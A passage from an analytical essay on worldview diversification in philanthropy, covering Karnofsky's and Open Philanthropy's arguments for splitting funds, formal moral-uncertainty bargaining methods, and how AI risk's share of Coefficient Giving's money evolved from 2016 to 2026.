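Karnofsky gave a related argument against splitting in a podcast interview with Ezra Klein (The New York Times, *Transcript*, 2021). He argued that a donor choosing between bed nets and deworming should be able to say how many times as valuable one is as the other, and should use the same ratio every time. A donor without a consistent ratio may be doing a little of everything to feel good. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) later made inconsistency the main objection to splitting.

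However, a funder that always maximises expected value may have to act on a worldview it hardly believes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) makes this criticism of the most influential way of averaging over moral theories. Karnofsky knew of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for it were more than 99% likely to be wrong. He himself was unsure which of several worldviews to act on. Intelligent people knew the arguments for each one and still rejected it, and he could imagine any of several seeming best after more careful thought. He found this uncertainty hard to model formally, but it led him to treat the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value.

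### Diminishing returns

If several worldviews are about equally strong, a funder can do more good by splitting its money among them, because the best opportunities under each one run out. Karnofsky guessed in 2016 that tens of millions of dollars a year, over the following decade or so, could pay for the best opportunities in a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk. Beyond that, ten times as much money might do only about twice as much good.

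He imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. Say one unit of money does 5 units of good in the strongest worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine, and ten units of money in one worldview do only twice as much good as one unit. A funder with ten units of money would do 5 × 2 = 10 units of good by giving it all to the strongest worldview, or 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 by giving one unit to each.

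An unequal split is better still. If ten times the money always does twice the good, then x units of money do about x⁰·³ times as much good as one unit, since 10⁰·³ ≈ 2. By the rule of matching margins, the strongest worldview should get ten times as much money as each of the others, or 10/19 of the total. The result depends heavily on how far ahead the strongest worldview is:

| Advantage of the strongest worldview | Good done by giving it everything | Good done by an equal split | Good done by the best split | Its share in the best split |
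|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 | 14 | 15.7 | 53% |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 | 22.6 | 72% |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 | 201.7 | 99% |

If the strongest worldview's advantage is more than nine times, giving it everything beats an equal split. The best split always leaves something for the others, because the formula makes the first few dollars in each worldview extremely valuable. But when the advantage is 100 times, the other nine share about 1% of the budget, which may not pay for the staff to find good grants.

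Karnofsky accepted this limit, writing that the argument holds only for worldviews with reasonably similar expected value and that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. Averaging on a human scale, for example, made cage-free campaigns 50 times as good as bed nets. If those were the only two options, the best split under the same formula would give bed nets about 0.4% of the money. A funder that accepts this scale therefore can't use diminishing returns to justify a large health budget.

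Karnofsky thought that hidden mistakes made the case for splitting stronger. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews, nobody knows which, really does 1,000 units of good per unit of money, and another does none. An equal split is certain to include the great success, so it does at least 1,008 units of good. A funder that puts everything into the apparent favourite has a 10% chance of having picked the great success and an 80% chance of having picked an ordinary case, so it can expect only

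2 × (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 5) = 208.

This advantage still comes from diminishing returns. The mistakes only bring the worldviews' average values closer together, to 104 for the favourite and 100.8 for each of the others. With constant returns, backing the favourite would do more good than an equal split, about 1,040 units compared with about 1,011. The example also assumes that a mistake can raise any worldview's value to the same 1,000. If a mistake instead multiplied a worldview's apparent value by 1,000, the favourite would still be five times as good as the others on average.

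Returns also fall much faster in some causes than in others. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) illustrates this with two malaria charities. On the scale Open Philanthropy uses for its funding bar, the first $10 million for a bed net charity might score 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can expand to places with only slightly less malaria. For a charity researching new treatments, the score might fall from 2,000x to 500x, because there may not be enough specialists to hire.

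In these examples, doubling the money does about 1.9 times as much good for bed nets but only 1.25 times as much for research. Karnofsky's formula gives 1.23, which is close to the figure for research but far below the one for bed nets. If returns fell as slowly everywhere as they do for bed nets, ten times the money would do about 8.6 times as much good. Backing the strongest of the ten worldviews would then beat an equal split by about 43 to 14.

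AI safety has absorbed far more than Karnofsky's tens of millions a year. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and much more in 2026. Returns probably now fall sharply only at a higher level of spending, though these figures don't show that they have stopped diminishing. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger explains that better AI systems had made experimental safety research more tractable by early 2025. By then the field was short mainly of money and talent, and no longer of useful research approaches. A funder that fixed its split in 2016 would not have adjusted to this change.

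A funder does not need to find the best split exactly. In a footnote to the 2022 update, Open Philanthropy estimated that giving GiveWell's charities $100 million too much or too little would do about as much harm as wasting $5 million. Near the best split, the next dollar does almost the same amount of good wherever it goes, so moving some money to the wrong place does little harm. But the estimate covers grants that Open Philanthropy could compare on one scale, and it would not apply to a funder far from the best split.

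These arguments don't give a small donor a reason to split money across worldviews. Someone who gives $100,000 a year will rarely use up the best opportunities in any cause, and Karnofsky did not think such a donor should diversify.

### An agreement behind a veil of ignorance

Comparing 5 units of good with 1 requires a common scale, and some worldviews may not share one. Karnofsky's next argument avoids the comparison by imagining worldviews as people with different values. He asks what these people would agree to do with their money if they negotiated before knowing how much each of them would have. He borrows the phrase "veil of ignorance" for this condition from the philosopher John Rawls, but notes that his version differs.

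In a simplified version on Good Ventures' blog, friends who have each bought a lottery ticket might agree that whoever wins should spend some of the money on what each of them wants.

The earlier numbers show why they would agree. Suppose ten friends each care about a different cause, and one of them will win ten units of money. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, it does 2 units of good by their standards, because ten times the money does twice the good. Each friend has a 10% chance of winning, so each expects 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units of good. If they agree to share the money equally, each cause gets one unit of money, which does 1 unit of good by the standards of the friend who cares about it. Each friend therefore expects five times as much good from the agreement as from going alone, and nobody has to judge whether one cause matters more than another. The eventual winner gives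 up only half of the good the money could have done for their own cause.

This argument also depends on diminishing returns. If ten units of money did ten times as much good as one, each friend would expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit of good without the agreement and would gain nothing by sharing. The friends must also not know their odds. A friend who knew she had a 60% chance of winning would expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units of good without the agreement, and would refuse an equal split.

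Open Philanthropy never made such an agreement. It already had the money, and a promise that people would have made in other circumstances doesn't obviously bind anyone. Karnofsky thought the agreement showed what it would be ethical to do. That is persuasive if the worldviews stand for real people whose values deserve respect, such as donors who care about animals and donors who don't, but less so if they are one funder's competing guesses about what is right, because the funder doesn't owe a mistaken guess a share of the money.

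The funder also has to decide which worldviews get a share. Karnofsky includes only those he finds plausible, so people with other values get nothing. The result of an equal split also depends on how the funder counts worldviews. For example, animals get two shares instead of one if concern for hens and concern for fish count as separate worldviews. These choices matter more because Open Philanthropy later used the idea of a fairness agreement to help set the sizes of the shares.

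### Outlier opportunities

In 2018 Open Philanthropy added what it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. It applies to a funder that finds two worldviews highly plausible and is deeply uncertain between them. Such a funder should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good by one worldview's standards if it means giving up only a modest and ordinary amount of good by the other's.

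In Open Philanthropy's example, a funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. Each dollar given to the campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life, which is worth improving 5 years of human life if a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a human. GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one year of human life by the same amount, so the campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar. A funder who used this common metric would give the campaigns the whole $100 million.

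The funder then discovers a promising treatment for a rare disease that could improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million. Nobody else will pay for it. At 2 years per dollar, it does 1,000 times as much good as GiveWell's charities but only 40% as much as the campaigns, so a funder using the common metric would reject it.

Karnofsky found a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway. The hens would lose 1% of the money, while people would gain ten times as much as GiveWell's charities could have achieved with the entire $100 million. But on the common metric, that $1 million would have improved a billion years of chicken life, equivalent to 5 million years of human life, so the funder is giving up 5 million to gain 2 million. Anyone who believes the 0.5% figure should find this troubling. The intuition may come partly from doubt about that figure, in which case the principle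 adds little to the general worry about common scales.

Whether an opportunity is an outlier also depends on what else is available. If GiveWell's ordinary charities also improved 2 years of human life per dollar, the treatment would no longer be an outlier and the principle would not apply to it, even though it would help the same patients and the hens would lose just as much. The patients' claim does not seem weaker just because other patients are also easy to help.

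Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was unclear how to apply the principle, but suggested that the first money spent on a worldview might often count as an outlier opportunity, because it pays for staff, the very best grants and advice to other donors. Karnofsky made a similar point to Klein, saying that with 10% of its budget Open Philanthropy could be the largest funder of farm animal welfare in the world and completely transform the field. This reasoning supports a modest programme in a neglected field. In a field with many other funders, the first 10% will transform much less, and even in a neglected field the principle gives no reason to keep adding money once the outlier opportunities have been funded.

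### Options, reputation and a visible record

Splitting also has practical benefits that don't depend on how worldviews compare. One is option value, the benefit of being able to change course. Karnofsky wrote in December 2016 that in ten years one worldview might look much stronger than the others, and it might not be the one he favoured at the time of writing. A funder needs years to hire specialists and get to know a field, so starting early would make it easier to change course.

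The AI work shows the value of starting early. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a $250,000 grant, its first to the student side project that became the MATS research fellowship programme. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. Berger spent most of his career at the organisation on global health and wellbeing, and according to Coefficient Giving's letter, he at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By March 2026 he saw continued rapid progress in AI as the default. A funder that had supported only global health would have been building its AI team a decade late. But Karnofsky was already prioritising AI risk in 2016, so a funder that followed his best guess might have built the same team without diversifying.

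Keeping an option open is also fairly cheap. In 2016 Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three others spending enough time on it to give informed feedback. He expected the benefit of adding more staff to fall rapidly. Option value can justify a small team and some early grants in each cause, but it can hardly justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on a worldview the funder thinks is probably mistaken.

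A funder with varied programmes can also advise more donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy hoped to influence the way many philanthropists choose causes, and feared that if it spent everything on animal welfare, its influence would depend on a few small and idiosyncratic fields. Karnofsky thought that if he had known less about AI risk, he would instinctively have distrusted a funder that gave little to straightforward help for the poor. But on this reasoning, health grants are valuable partly because they affect other people's opinions of the funder, and those opinions might change if donors learned that this was a reason for the grants.

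Karnofsky also expected lessons to carry over between causes. For example, staff could look at a field with many organisations to see what a neglected field lacked. Variety would make the organisation a more interesting place to work and help it recruit, though he did not think this alone justified diversification.

The benefit with the closest link to hits-based giving is a visible record. A funder that backs a single long shot may make excellent decisions and never have a success, or have one by luck. Suppose it instead backs ten independent causes, each with a 10% chance of a hit. Its chance of at least one hit rises from 10% to

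1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Karnofsky thought that no hits in ten causes would be some evidence of bad judgement. In this example, though, a funder with good judgement would still have no hits 35% of the time. He also conceded that there were few bets and that many relied on the same reasoning, so they might fail together.

Success in one cause is weak evidence of success in another. In his letter, Berger credits grants to proven health programmes with saving over 100,000 lives, and the farm animal work with improving the lives of over 3 billion animals. For AI, he lists the researchers and organisations that the grants supported but reports no measured reduction in risk. The health and animal results may make other people more willing to trust the organisation's judgement, but they don't show whether its AI grants are working.

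### The turn to moral pluralism

When Coefficient Giving rewrote its explanation in 2025, it kept the argument from diminishing returns and most of the practical benefits but dropped the veil of ignorance argument. It now calls moral pluralism the most compelling argument, the idea that thoughtful people hold different values and there is plausibly no neutral way to decide who is right. It therefore accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

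Coefficient Giving needs this concession because it doubts that worldviews share a common scale. The concession does not follow from diminishing returns, since splitting the money in the example of the ten worldviews did the most good by a single standard. Coefficient Giving offers diminishing returns as a further reason for splitting in case there is a common scale. It recognises that this reason is weaker if one worldview is overwhelmingly stronger than the rest, but says that incommensurability makes it doubt that one is. However, if two worldviews have no common scale, a funder can't say whether they are close in value or far apart.

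Pluralism alone also doesn't justify splitting money. Someone who can't rank two careers can reasonably choose either one without doing half of each. A funder needs another principle to justify funding multiple worldviews, such as fairness between people with different values, and the veil of ignorance argument provided one.

Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find it intuitively attractive to divide donations in proportion to one's confidence in each moral theory, but point out that existing accounts of moral uncertainty do not support doing so. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

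Caution might also justify splitting. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, derives a split from the minimax rule, which judges each option by its worst case. A risk-neutral funder would reject that rule. Another post, *the train to crazy town*, suggests that putting everything into the best prospect may suit ideal agents but is too risky for everyone else. This argument fits better with Karnofsky's distrust of long calculations, because even a risk-neutral funder should worry that its estimates are wrong. But it is a reason to limit how much depends on one chain of reasoning, and it would apply even if all worldviews shared a scale.

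In practice, Coefficient Giving still compares worldviews to some extent. Berger's letter, published four months after Open Philanthropy took that name, describes trying to equalise marginal returns "within and sometimes across cause areas". Doing this across cause areas requires some exchange rate between them.

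## Methods for deciding each worldview's share

A funder that splits its money among worldviews must decide how much each one gets. The simplest method is an equal split, which Karnofsky used as a starting point in 2018 but called "blunt and unprincipled". An equal split could give a worldview he barely believed as much money as one he found compelling. Open Philanthropy proposed instead to weigh how credible each worldview is, how much good is at stake if it is right, what deals people with different worldviews would make, and the organisation's own practical needs.

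### Credence and value at stake

A person's credence in a worldview is the probability they assign to it being right. Karnofsky suggested estimating this as the chance that they would endorse the worldview after reflecting for a very long time. Nobody can finish that reflection before setting a budget, and he accepted that the figure would be a subjective judgement.

Credence can conflict with value at stake. In Open Philanthropy's example, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B. But if B is right, its best grants do 1,000 times as much good as A's best grants do if A is right. If the funder has $100 million, the simplest rules give very different results:

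- An equal split gives each worldview $50 million.
- Dividing by credence gives A $80 million and B $20 million.
- Going by value at stake, a dollar spent on A does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of expected good and a dollar spent on B does 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. B's grants are 250 times as good, so B gets everything unless its returns diminish very steeply.

Karnofsky expected a compromise between the last two rules but did not say how much weight each should get. If a funder divided half the money by each rule, A would get $40 million and B $60 million. If it divided 90% by credence and 10% by value at stake, A would get $72 million and B $28 million. The funder's beliefs about A and B are the same in both cases, so the result depends heavily on a weighting that those beliefs do not determine.

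### Practical allocations

Karnofsky wanted some of the money to serve purposes that none of the worldviews directly required. Besides the research budget, he wanted a policy programme, partly to gain experience with policy grants, and an allocation for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't rely on exotic or speculative claims.

The organisation's other board members shared his intuition about straightforward charity, but generally not his explanation that it would be a costly and credible signal of good values. They worried more about self-deception, because many of the other programmes had become so ambitious.

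This bucket worked as a minimum, which Open Philanthropy would top up only if the other rules left such charities with less than about a tenth of the money. If worldview A in the example favoured these charities, the minimum would change nothing under the credence rule, because A already gets $80 million. Under the rule based on value at stake, the minimum would raise A's share from nothing to $10 million.

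Karnofsky planned to have interested staff write down their preferred shares, compare them and discuss the largest disagreements. They might also enter their credences in a shared spreadsheet and look at the median answers before the donors made the final decision. He expected to change budgets gradually, because specialists need stable funding to plan their work. Each budget would have its own funding bar, so staff would compare a longtermist grant only with the last longtermist grant they would otherwise make.

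### How a fairness agreement works

The deals in the 2018 framework build on the veil of ignorance. Open Philanthropy imagined a longtermist and a near-termist agreeing to move money to longtermist buckets if the risk of civilisation permanently collapsing within 100 years turned out to be above some level, and to near-termist buckets if it was below another. It did not give the levels, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows why both might agree.

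1. Before learning how dangerous the century is, the longtermist and the near-termist each have $50 million. They think high risk and low risk are equally likely.
2. By the longtermist's standards, a dollar does 10 units of good if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. By the near-termist's standards, a dollar does 1 unit of good either way.
3. They agree that the longtermist will hand over all $50 million if the risk is low, and the near-termist will hand over $30 million if it is high.
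4. Without the deal, the longtermist expects 0.5 × 50 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 × 1 = 275 million units of good. With it, the longtermist expects 0.5 × 80 × 10 = 400 million.
5. The near-termist expects 50 million units without the deal and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 million with it.
6. The funder investigates and finds that the risk is high. It acts as if the two had made this deal, giving $80 million to longtermist work and $20 million to near-termist work.

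Both people expect to gain from this deal, but any payment between $5 million and $50 million in the high-risk case would also leave both better off in expectation. The longtermist's share could therefore be anything from 55% to 100%, and the funder needs another rule to choose within that range.

The result also depends on how likely the two people had thought high risk was. If they had thought it was 90% likely, the near-termist would have agreed to hand over at most about $5.6 million, because the low-risk case that would make up for the loss was so unlikely. A longtermist therefore gains most from a fairness agreement when the risk turns out to be unexpectedly high.

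Karnofsky expected longtermists to do well under such agreements. Few other philanthropists worked on catastrophic risks, and if his forecast for transformative AI was right, it was an unusually good time to influence the long-run future. Open Philanthropy also considered correcting for other donors' choices. If two worldviews seemed equally appealing but 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, fairness might be a reason to favour the other. Karnofsky said his views on how to identify these agreements were quite unsettled.

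### Cotra's account in 2021

In *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview with Robert Wiblin for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described three ways to divide the money: give it all to the worldview with the most at stake, divide it by credence, or use fairness agreements. She would have used a mixture. She guessed that her colleagues' preferred shares for longtermism might not differ by more than a factor of two.

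Cotra found the basic idea of fairness agreements compelling but saw no clearly correct starting point for them. For example, it is unclear whether there are more animals on factory farms than we should have expected. The number is horrifying, but someone who understood the economic incentives at the start of the Industrial Revolution might have predicted it.

One option was to imagine a deal made in the 1800s, when philanthropy was becoming significant. People who cared most about global poverty might have chosen to receive more of their money in the 1960s, while those who cared about animals or extinction might have chosen roughly the present. Cotra preferred a more recent starting point, around 2010, when the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy were new to the work. If they were later surprised by how easy it was to help chickens, they should give more to animals. They could also agree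 in advance to give longtermists more if AI risk proved larger or easier to reduce than they currently thought. Wiblin objected that the views of a few staff members in 2010 seemed an arbitrary basis for the decision.

Suppose people with different worldviews had agreed on how to divide money before knowing how large the universe was. A longtermist who thinks a future with twice as many happy people is twice as good would most want money in the largest possible universe. Cotra thought such a person would give up nearly all influence in smaller universes to get it. If ours is one of the smaller ones, enforcing the deal would leave longtermists with almost nothing.

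She compared this to the St Petersburg paradox, a gamble with an infinite expected value even though every possible prize is finite. If the universe has size 2 with probability 1/2, size 4 with probability 1/4, size 8 with probability 1/8, and so on, each possibility adds 1 to the expected size, so the total is infinite. Universes up to any given size account for only a finite part of this total, so the longtermist would give up all the money in them for even a slightly larger share in all larger ones.

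When Cotra later took questions online, she agreed that her argument needed this infinite expected size, and not only some chance of every possible size. If the probabilities were instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, every size would still be possible, but the expected size would be only 3. Half of that would come from the smallest universe, so a longtermist would want a great deal in return for giving up the money in that universe.

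The questioner also suggested that one civilisation might have only a finite influence even in an infinite universe, because it would share the universe with many others. Cotra thought each civilisation might still have an infinite effect, for instance through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. But she had no precise definition of how much value a civilisation can affect.

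In the interview, Cotra had already suggested dividing perhaps a quarter of the money by fairness agreements, and only part of that quarter by deals that go back to the beginning of the universe. This limits how much of the budget a strange argument could affect, but the choice of a quarter is a judgement rather than the result of an agreement.

Wiblin also raised the difficulty that someone might value helping a single person so highly that every successful grant would be an astonishing opportunity by their standards. Cotra replied that a funder must first decide which worldviews to admit. Her example, quoted by 80,000 Hours, was "charity starts at home", which Open Philanthropy excluded because it wanted to help people impartially. A funder can't use fairness agreements to make that choice, because only worldviews already admitted take part in them.

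### Formal methods on the same example

Philosophers have developed more precise methods for acting under moral uncertainty. We can compare them using the earlier example of the funder with $100 million and 80% credence in A. We assume that grants favored by one worldview have no value under the other, and that returns do not diminish.

| Method | Worldview A | Worldview B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | $0 | $100 million |
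| Variance normalisation | $100 million | $0 |
| Nash bargaining | $80 million | $20 million |
| Moral parliament, with a compromise | $80 million | $20 million |
| Moral parliament, without a compromise | $100 million | $0 |
| Property rights | $80 million | $20 million |

An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it under a given moral theory. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is an expected value calculation that uses choiceworthiness as the value and credence in each moral theory as the probability. This is the rule based on value at stake, under which B wins by 200 to 0.8.

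Variance normalisation first rescales the theories so that their scores are equally spread out across the available options, which is meant to give each theory equal influence. This removes the factor of 1,000, so a dollar for A scores 0.8 and a dollar for B scores 0.2. A now gets all the money, although the facts and credences are the same as before.

Rescaling can also make a choice depend on an option that nobody would pick. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe a grantmaker who is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Four applications arrive:

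| Application | Score if all animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grantmaker gives each theory 50% credence. Without the rat experiment, variance normalisation favours eradicating the disease. Adding the experiment widens the spread of scores on the animal-inclusive theory so much that, after normalisation, the differences between the other three projects shrink and cash for poor communities narrowly wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only among serious contenders, leaving out any project that another beats on one theory and at least matches on the other.

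Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, treats the theories as people negotiating over the money. It picks the option with the highest product of their gains compared with having no agreement, and raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory. If A's share of the money is a, and each side would get nothing without an agreement, the funder maximises

a⁰·⁸ × (1 − a)⁰·²,

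which is highest when a is 0.8. Multiplying all of B's values by 1,000 does not change the answer.

The method requires an assumption about what would happen if the talks failed, but because the talks are imaginary, no fact determines which assumption is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possibilities, including the worst result for each side, doing nothing, and a lottery in which the winning theory decides everything. They also show that Nash bargaining can rate splitting a budget and gambling with it as equally good. In our example, an 80% chance of giving A the whole $100 million is as good as giving A $80 million for certain. They doubt that most people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to draw lots.

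A more practical problem is that Nash bargaining can give a different answer when a funder combines several decisions. Their character Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a commonsense one. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. The donation matters much more than the killing under the utilitarian theory, and much less under the commonsense theory. If Jenny treats the decisions separately, Nash bargaining has her toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, she refuses to kill and gives to reducing extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10 under both theories. A funder that negotiates each year's budget or each grant separately could miss such compromises. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising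 expected choiceworthiness is better.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credibility, so a theory with 80% credibility gets 80 of 100 delegates and one with 20% gets 20. The delegates bargain believing that a lottery will choose the winning option, with odds in proportion to the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins, so the funder never has to carry out a plan that only a small minority supports.

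In the example, a guaranteed split of $80 million to $20 million is worth exactly as much to each side as the lottery, so both can agree to it, but neither has a strong reason to. If they don't agree, A's delegates outvote B's and A gets everything. With three equally credible theories, a parliament may prefer grant X to grant Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a funder could avoid this by putting every decision it will ever face to a single vote, but that vote would be too complicated to give much practical guidance.

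In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd defends a theory that leads more directly to proportional shares. Lloyd imagines an agent for each moral theory, who owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that theory and can trade with the other agents. In the example, A's agent owns $80 million, B's agent owns $20 million, and they have nothing to trade. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a similar approach, in which agents receive resources according to the credence in their theories and then bargain.

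Nash bargaining and property rights can give a worldview different shares if its returns diminish. Suppose the good done by A's standards rises only with the square root of the money A gets. Nash bargaining then cuts A's share from 80% to 67%, while under property rights A's agent still owns 80%. Lloyd objects to a similar result in which an agent gets less for being more averse to risk. A cut for diminishing returns is easier to defend, because A's last few million dollars do less good by A's own standards.

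Trade becomes valuable when opportunities arrive at different times. In one of Lloyd's examples, two agents representing equally credible theories share 100 units of money now and another 100 later. One theory's best option is available only now, and the other's only later. If each agent spends half the money each time, each achieves 750 units of good by its own theory's standards. If one agent directs all the money now and the other directs it all later, each achieves 1,100. A funder could do the same by giving more to AI risk in some years and more to global health in others.

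Lloyd credits Karnofsky's essays with sketching some of these ideas earlier, but disagrees with Karnofsky about deals that people make in ignorance. In another of Lloyd's examples, two agents make a contract when there is only a 20% chance that a second sum of money will arrive. When it does arrive, the contract would put about 75% of it into one option. Lloyd instead asks what the agents would have agreed had they known the money was coming, and gets about 55%, on the grounds that the decision should not be subject to the "dead hand" of past evidence.

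A fairness agreement is meant to enforce a deal based on past ignorance. In the deal between the longtermist and the near-termist, the near-termist would never have promised $30 million if they had known that the risk was high. By Lloyd's reasoning, each should keep $50 million. Two funders with the same credences and evidence could then give longtermist work either 50% or 80% of the budget, depending only on whether they honour hypothetical bargains.

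Rethink Priorities has built an online moral parliament in which users set the number of delegates for each worldview, choose a method of combining their views and compare the resulting budgets. Another of its tools builds a portfolio from a user's attitude to risk and assumptions about returns. A funder can use such tools to find out which assumptions affect its budget most, but it still has to choose the method and supply the credences.

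Coefficient Giving did not adopt any of these methods as a rule when it rewrote its explanation of worldview diversification in 2025. It generally divides money by credibility, which in the 80/20 example would give A most of the money and make the factor of 1,000 largely irrelevant. But staff have no precise formula for turning credibility into dollars.

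## What has set AI risk's share of the money, 2016 to 2026

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published rough expectations for its giving over the next one to five years. Karnofsky warned that they could easily change. He expected to recommend:

- at least 50% of all available capital for longtermist buckets, including AI risk
- about 10% for straightforward charity, which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations
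- at least $50 million a year for policy work and another $50 million a year for scientific research.

He also expected to recommend a significant amount for farm animals, but gave no percentage.

The percentages are shares of all the money available for giving, not of any one year's grants. The difference matters when a funder has spent little of its money. Suppose a funder with $10 billion has given away $2 billion, 30% of it to longtermist work. The funder can still bring that share to half of the whole pool by giving longtermist work 55% of the remaining $8 billion.

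### The years of holding back

Open Philanthropy was deliberately spending slowly in 2016. It budgeted 5% of its available capital and expected to give less than that. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, asked whether a dollar would do more good given to GiveWell's charities right away or kept as the "last dollar", to be given years later when the money was running out.

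He imagined four ways in which a much better use for billions of dollars might turn up. One was that AI risk or biosecurity would come to need that much. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a gift to GiveWell's charities, the chance that at least one would happen was

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

Since 0.34 × 5 = 1.7, saving the dollar would be better in expectation even if it achieved nothing in every other case. Karnofsky called his conclusion very tentative and unstable. He also thought cutting grants each time he changed his mind would make it hard for charities to plan, so Open Philanthropy kept supporting GiveWell's charities.

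The 10% for straightforward charity could also be spent unevenly over time. Half of it was set at 5% of each year's giving, so that some money went to people in need every year. The other half was 5% of the whole pool, to be spent whenever it would do the most good. GiveWell chose to spend this second half quickly, at a rate that would use it up in about five years. After subtracting funding for GiveWell itself and for its grants to newer charities, Open Philanthropy arrived at $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

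In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported well over $100 million in grants across the six main programmes, which ranged from AI to criminal justice reform. Another $70 million or so, at most about 40% of the combined total, went to GiveWell's top charities and its newer grantees. Open Philanthropy could have expanded its near-termist programmes that year, but it chose to keep more money in reserve while it settled its priorities. It expected to give a great deal to longtermist work later, when more was ready to fund.

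The pattern had not reversed by 2022. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger put the division of all funding through that year at roughly 70% for global health and wellbeing, which also covered farm animals and science, and 30% for longtermist work. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $650 million in grants and allocated $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations. GiveWell's share was therefore about half, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because charities may receive an allocation in a later year.

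In 2018 Karnofsky wrote that giving more than 50% to straightforward charity would clearly be too much if other grants seemed likely to do far more good. He also treated 10% as a minimum, so giving more did not break the rule. The longtermist share, by contrast, was well short of 50% of grants at the end of the five years, and only the money still in reserve could make up the difference. The annual reviews list many policy and science grants but give no yearly total for either field, so they don't show whether Open Philanthropy kept to its two $50 million minimums.

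### AI, biosecurity and GiveWell since 2024

The figures for recent years are more detailed. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published totals for its AI and biosecurity commitments, and the table shows these alongside its funding for GiveWell's recommendations.

| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
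| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 87 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All giving | about 670 | over 1,000 | no total yet |
| AI dollars per dollar to GiveWell | 1.9 | 3.5 | about 1 |

The AI figures cover technical research, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training new researchers. They may leave out some AI policy grants. In its letter of March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that technical research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. It also reported that its total giving grew by over 50% to more than $1 billion in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about $670 million. The 2025 figure for GiveWell is the yearly average of the three-year, $300 million commitment that Open Philanthropy made in October 2023.

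On this basis, AI's share of all giving rose from about 25% in 2024 to about 35% in 2025. Adding biosecurity raises the shares to 30% and 42%. If the AI figures omit substantial policy work, the true shares are higher, and the 2025 share could be close to the 50% Karnofsky expected.

We can only roughly estimate AI's share for 2026. About $480 million of the 2025 total went to everything outside the three rows for AI, biosecurity and GiveWell. If that amount stayed the same in 2026, total giving would be about $2.6 billion and AI's share about 38%. If it doubled, AI's share would be about 32%. AI grants will have roughly tripled in a year, but AI's share will have hardly changed.

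That $480 million includes farm animal welfare, along with science, housing, lead exposure and other work. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that it was significantly increasing its giving for farm animals, but gave no amount. A reader of the 2023 review had already complained that Open Philanthropy did not say how it divided the health and wellbeing portfolio between people and animals. Without that split, nobody can calculate the animals' share on the same basis as the others. Berger (2025) acknowledged in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the public database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, so adding up individual grants would not solve the problem.

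A year's commitments can also differ from what grantees spend that year. Redwood Research's new funding of more than $70 million covers two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three. In December 2025, when GiveWell's allocation was only $175 million, Coefficient Giving already expected that GiveWell would be unable to spend all of it in 2026. A few large decisions can also greatly change the yearly total, since Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone.

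### How a funding bar becomes a budget

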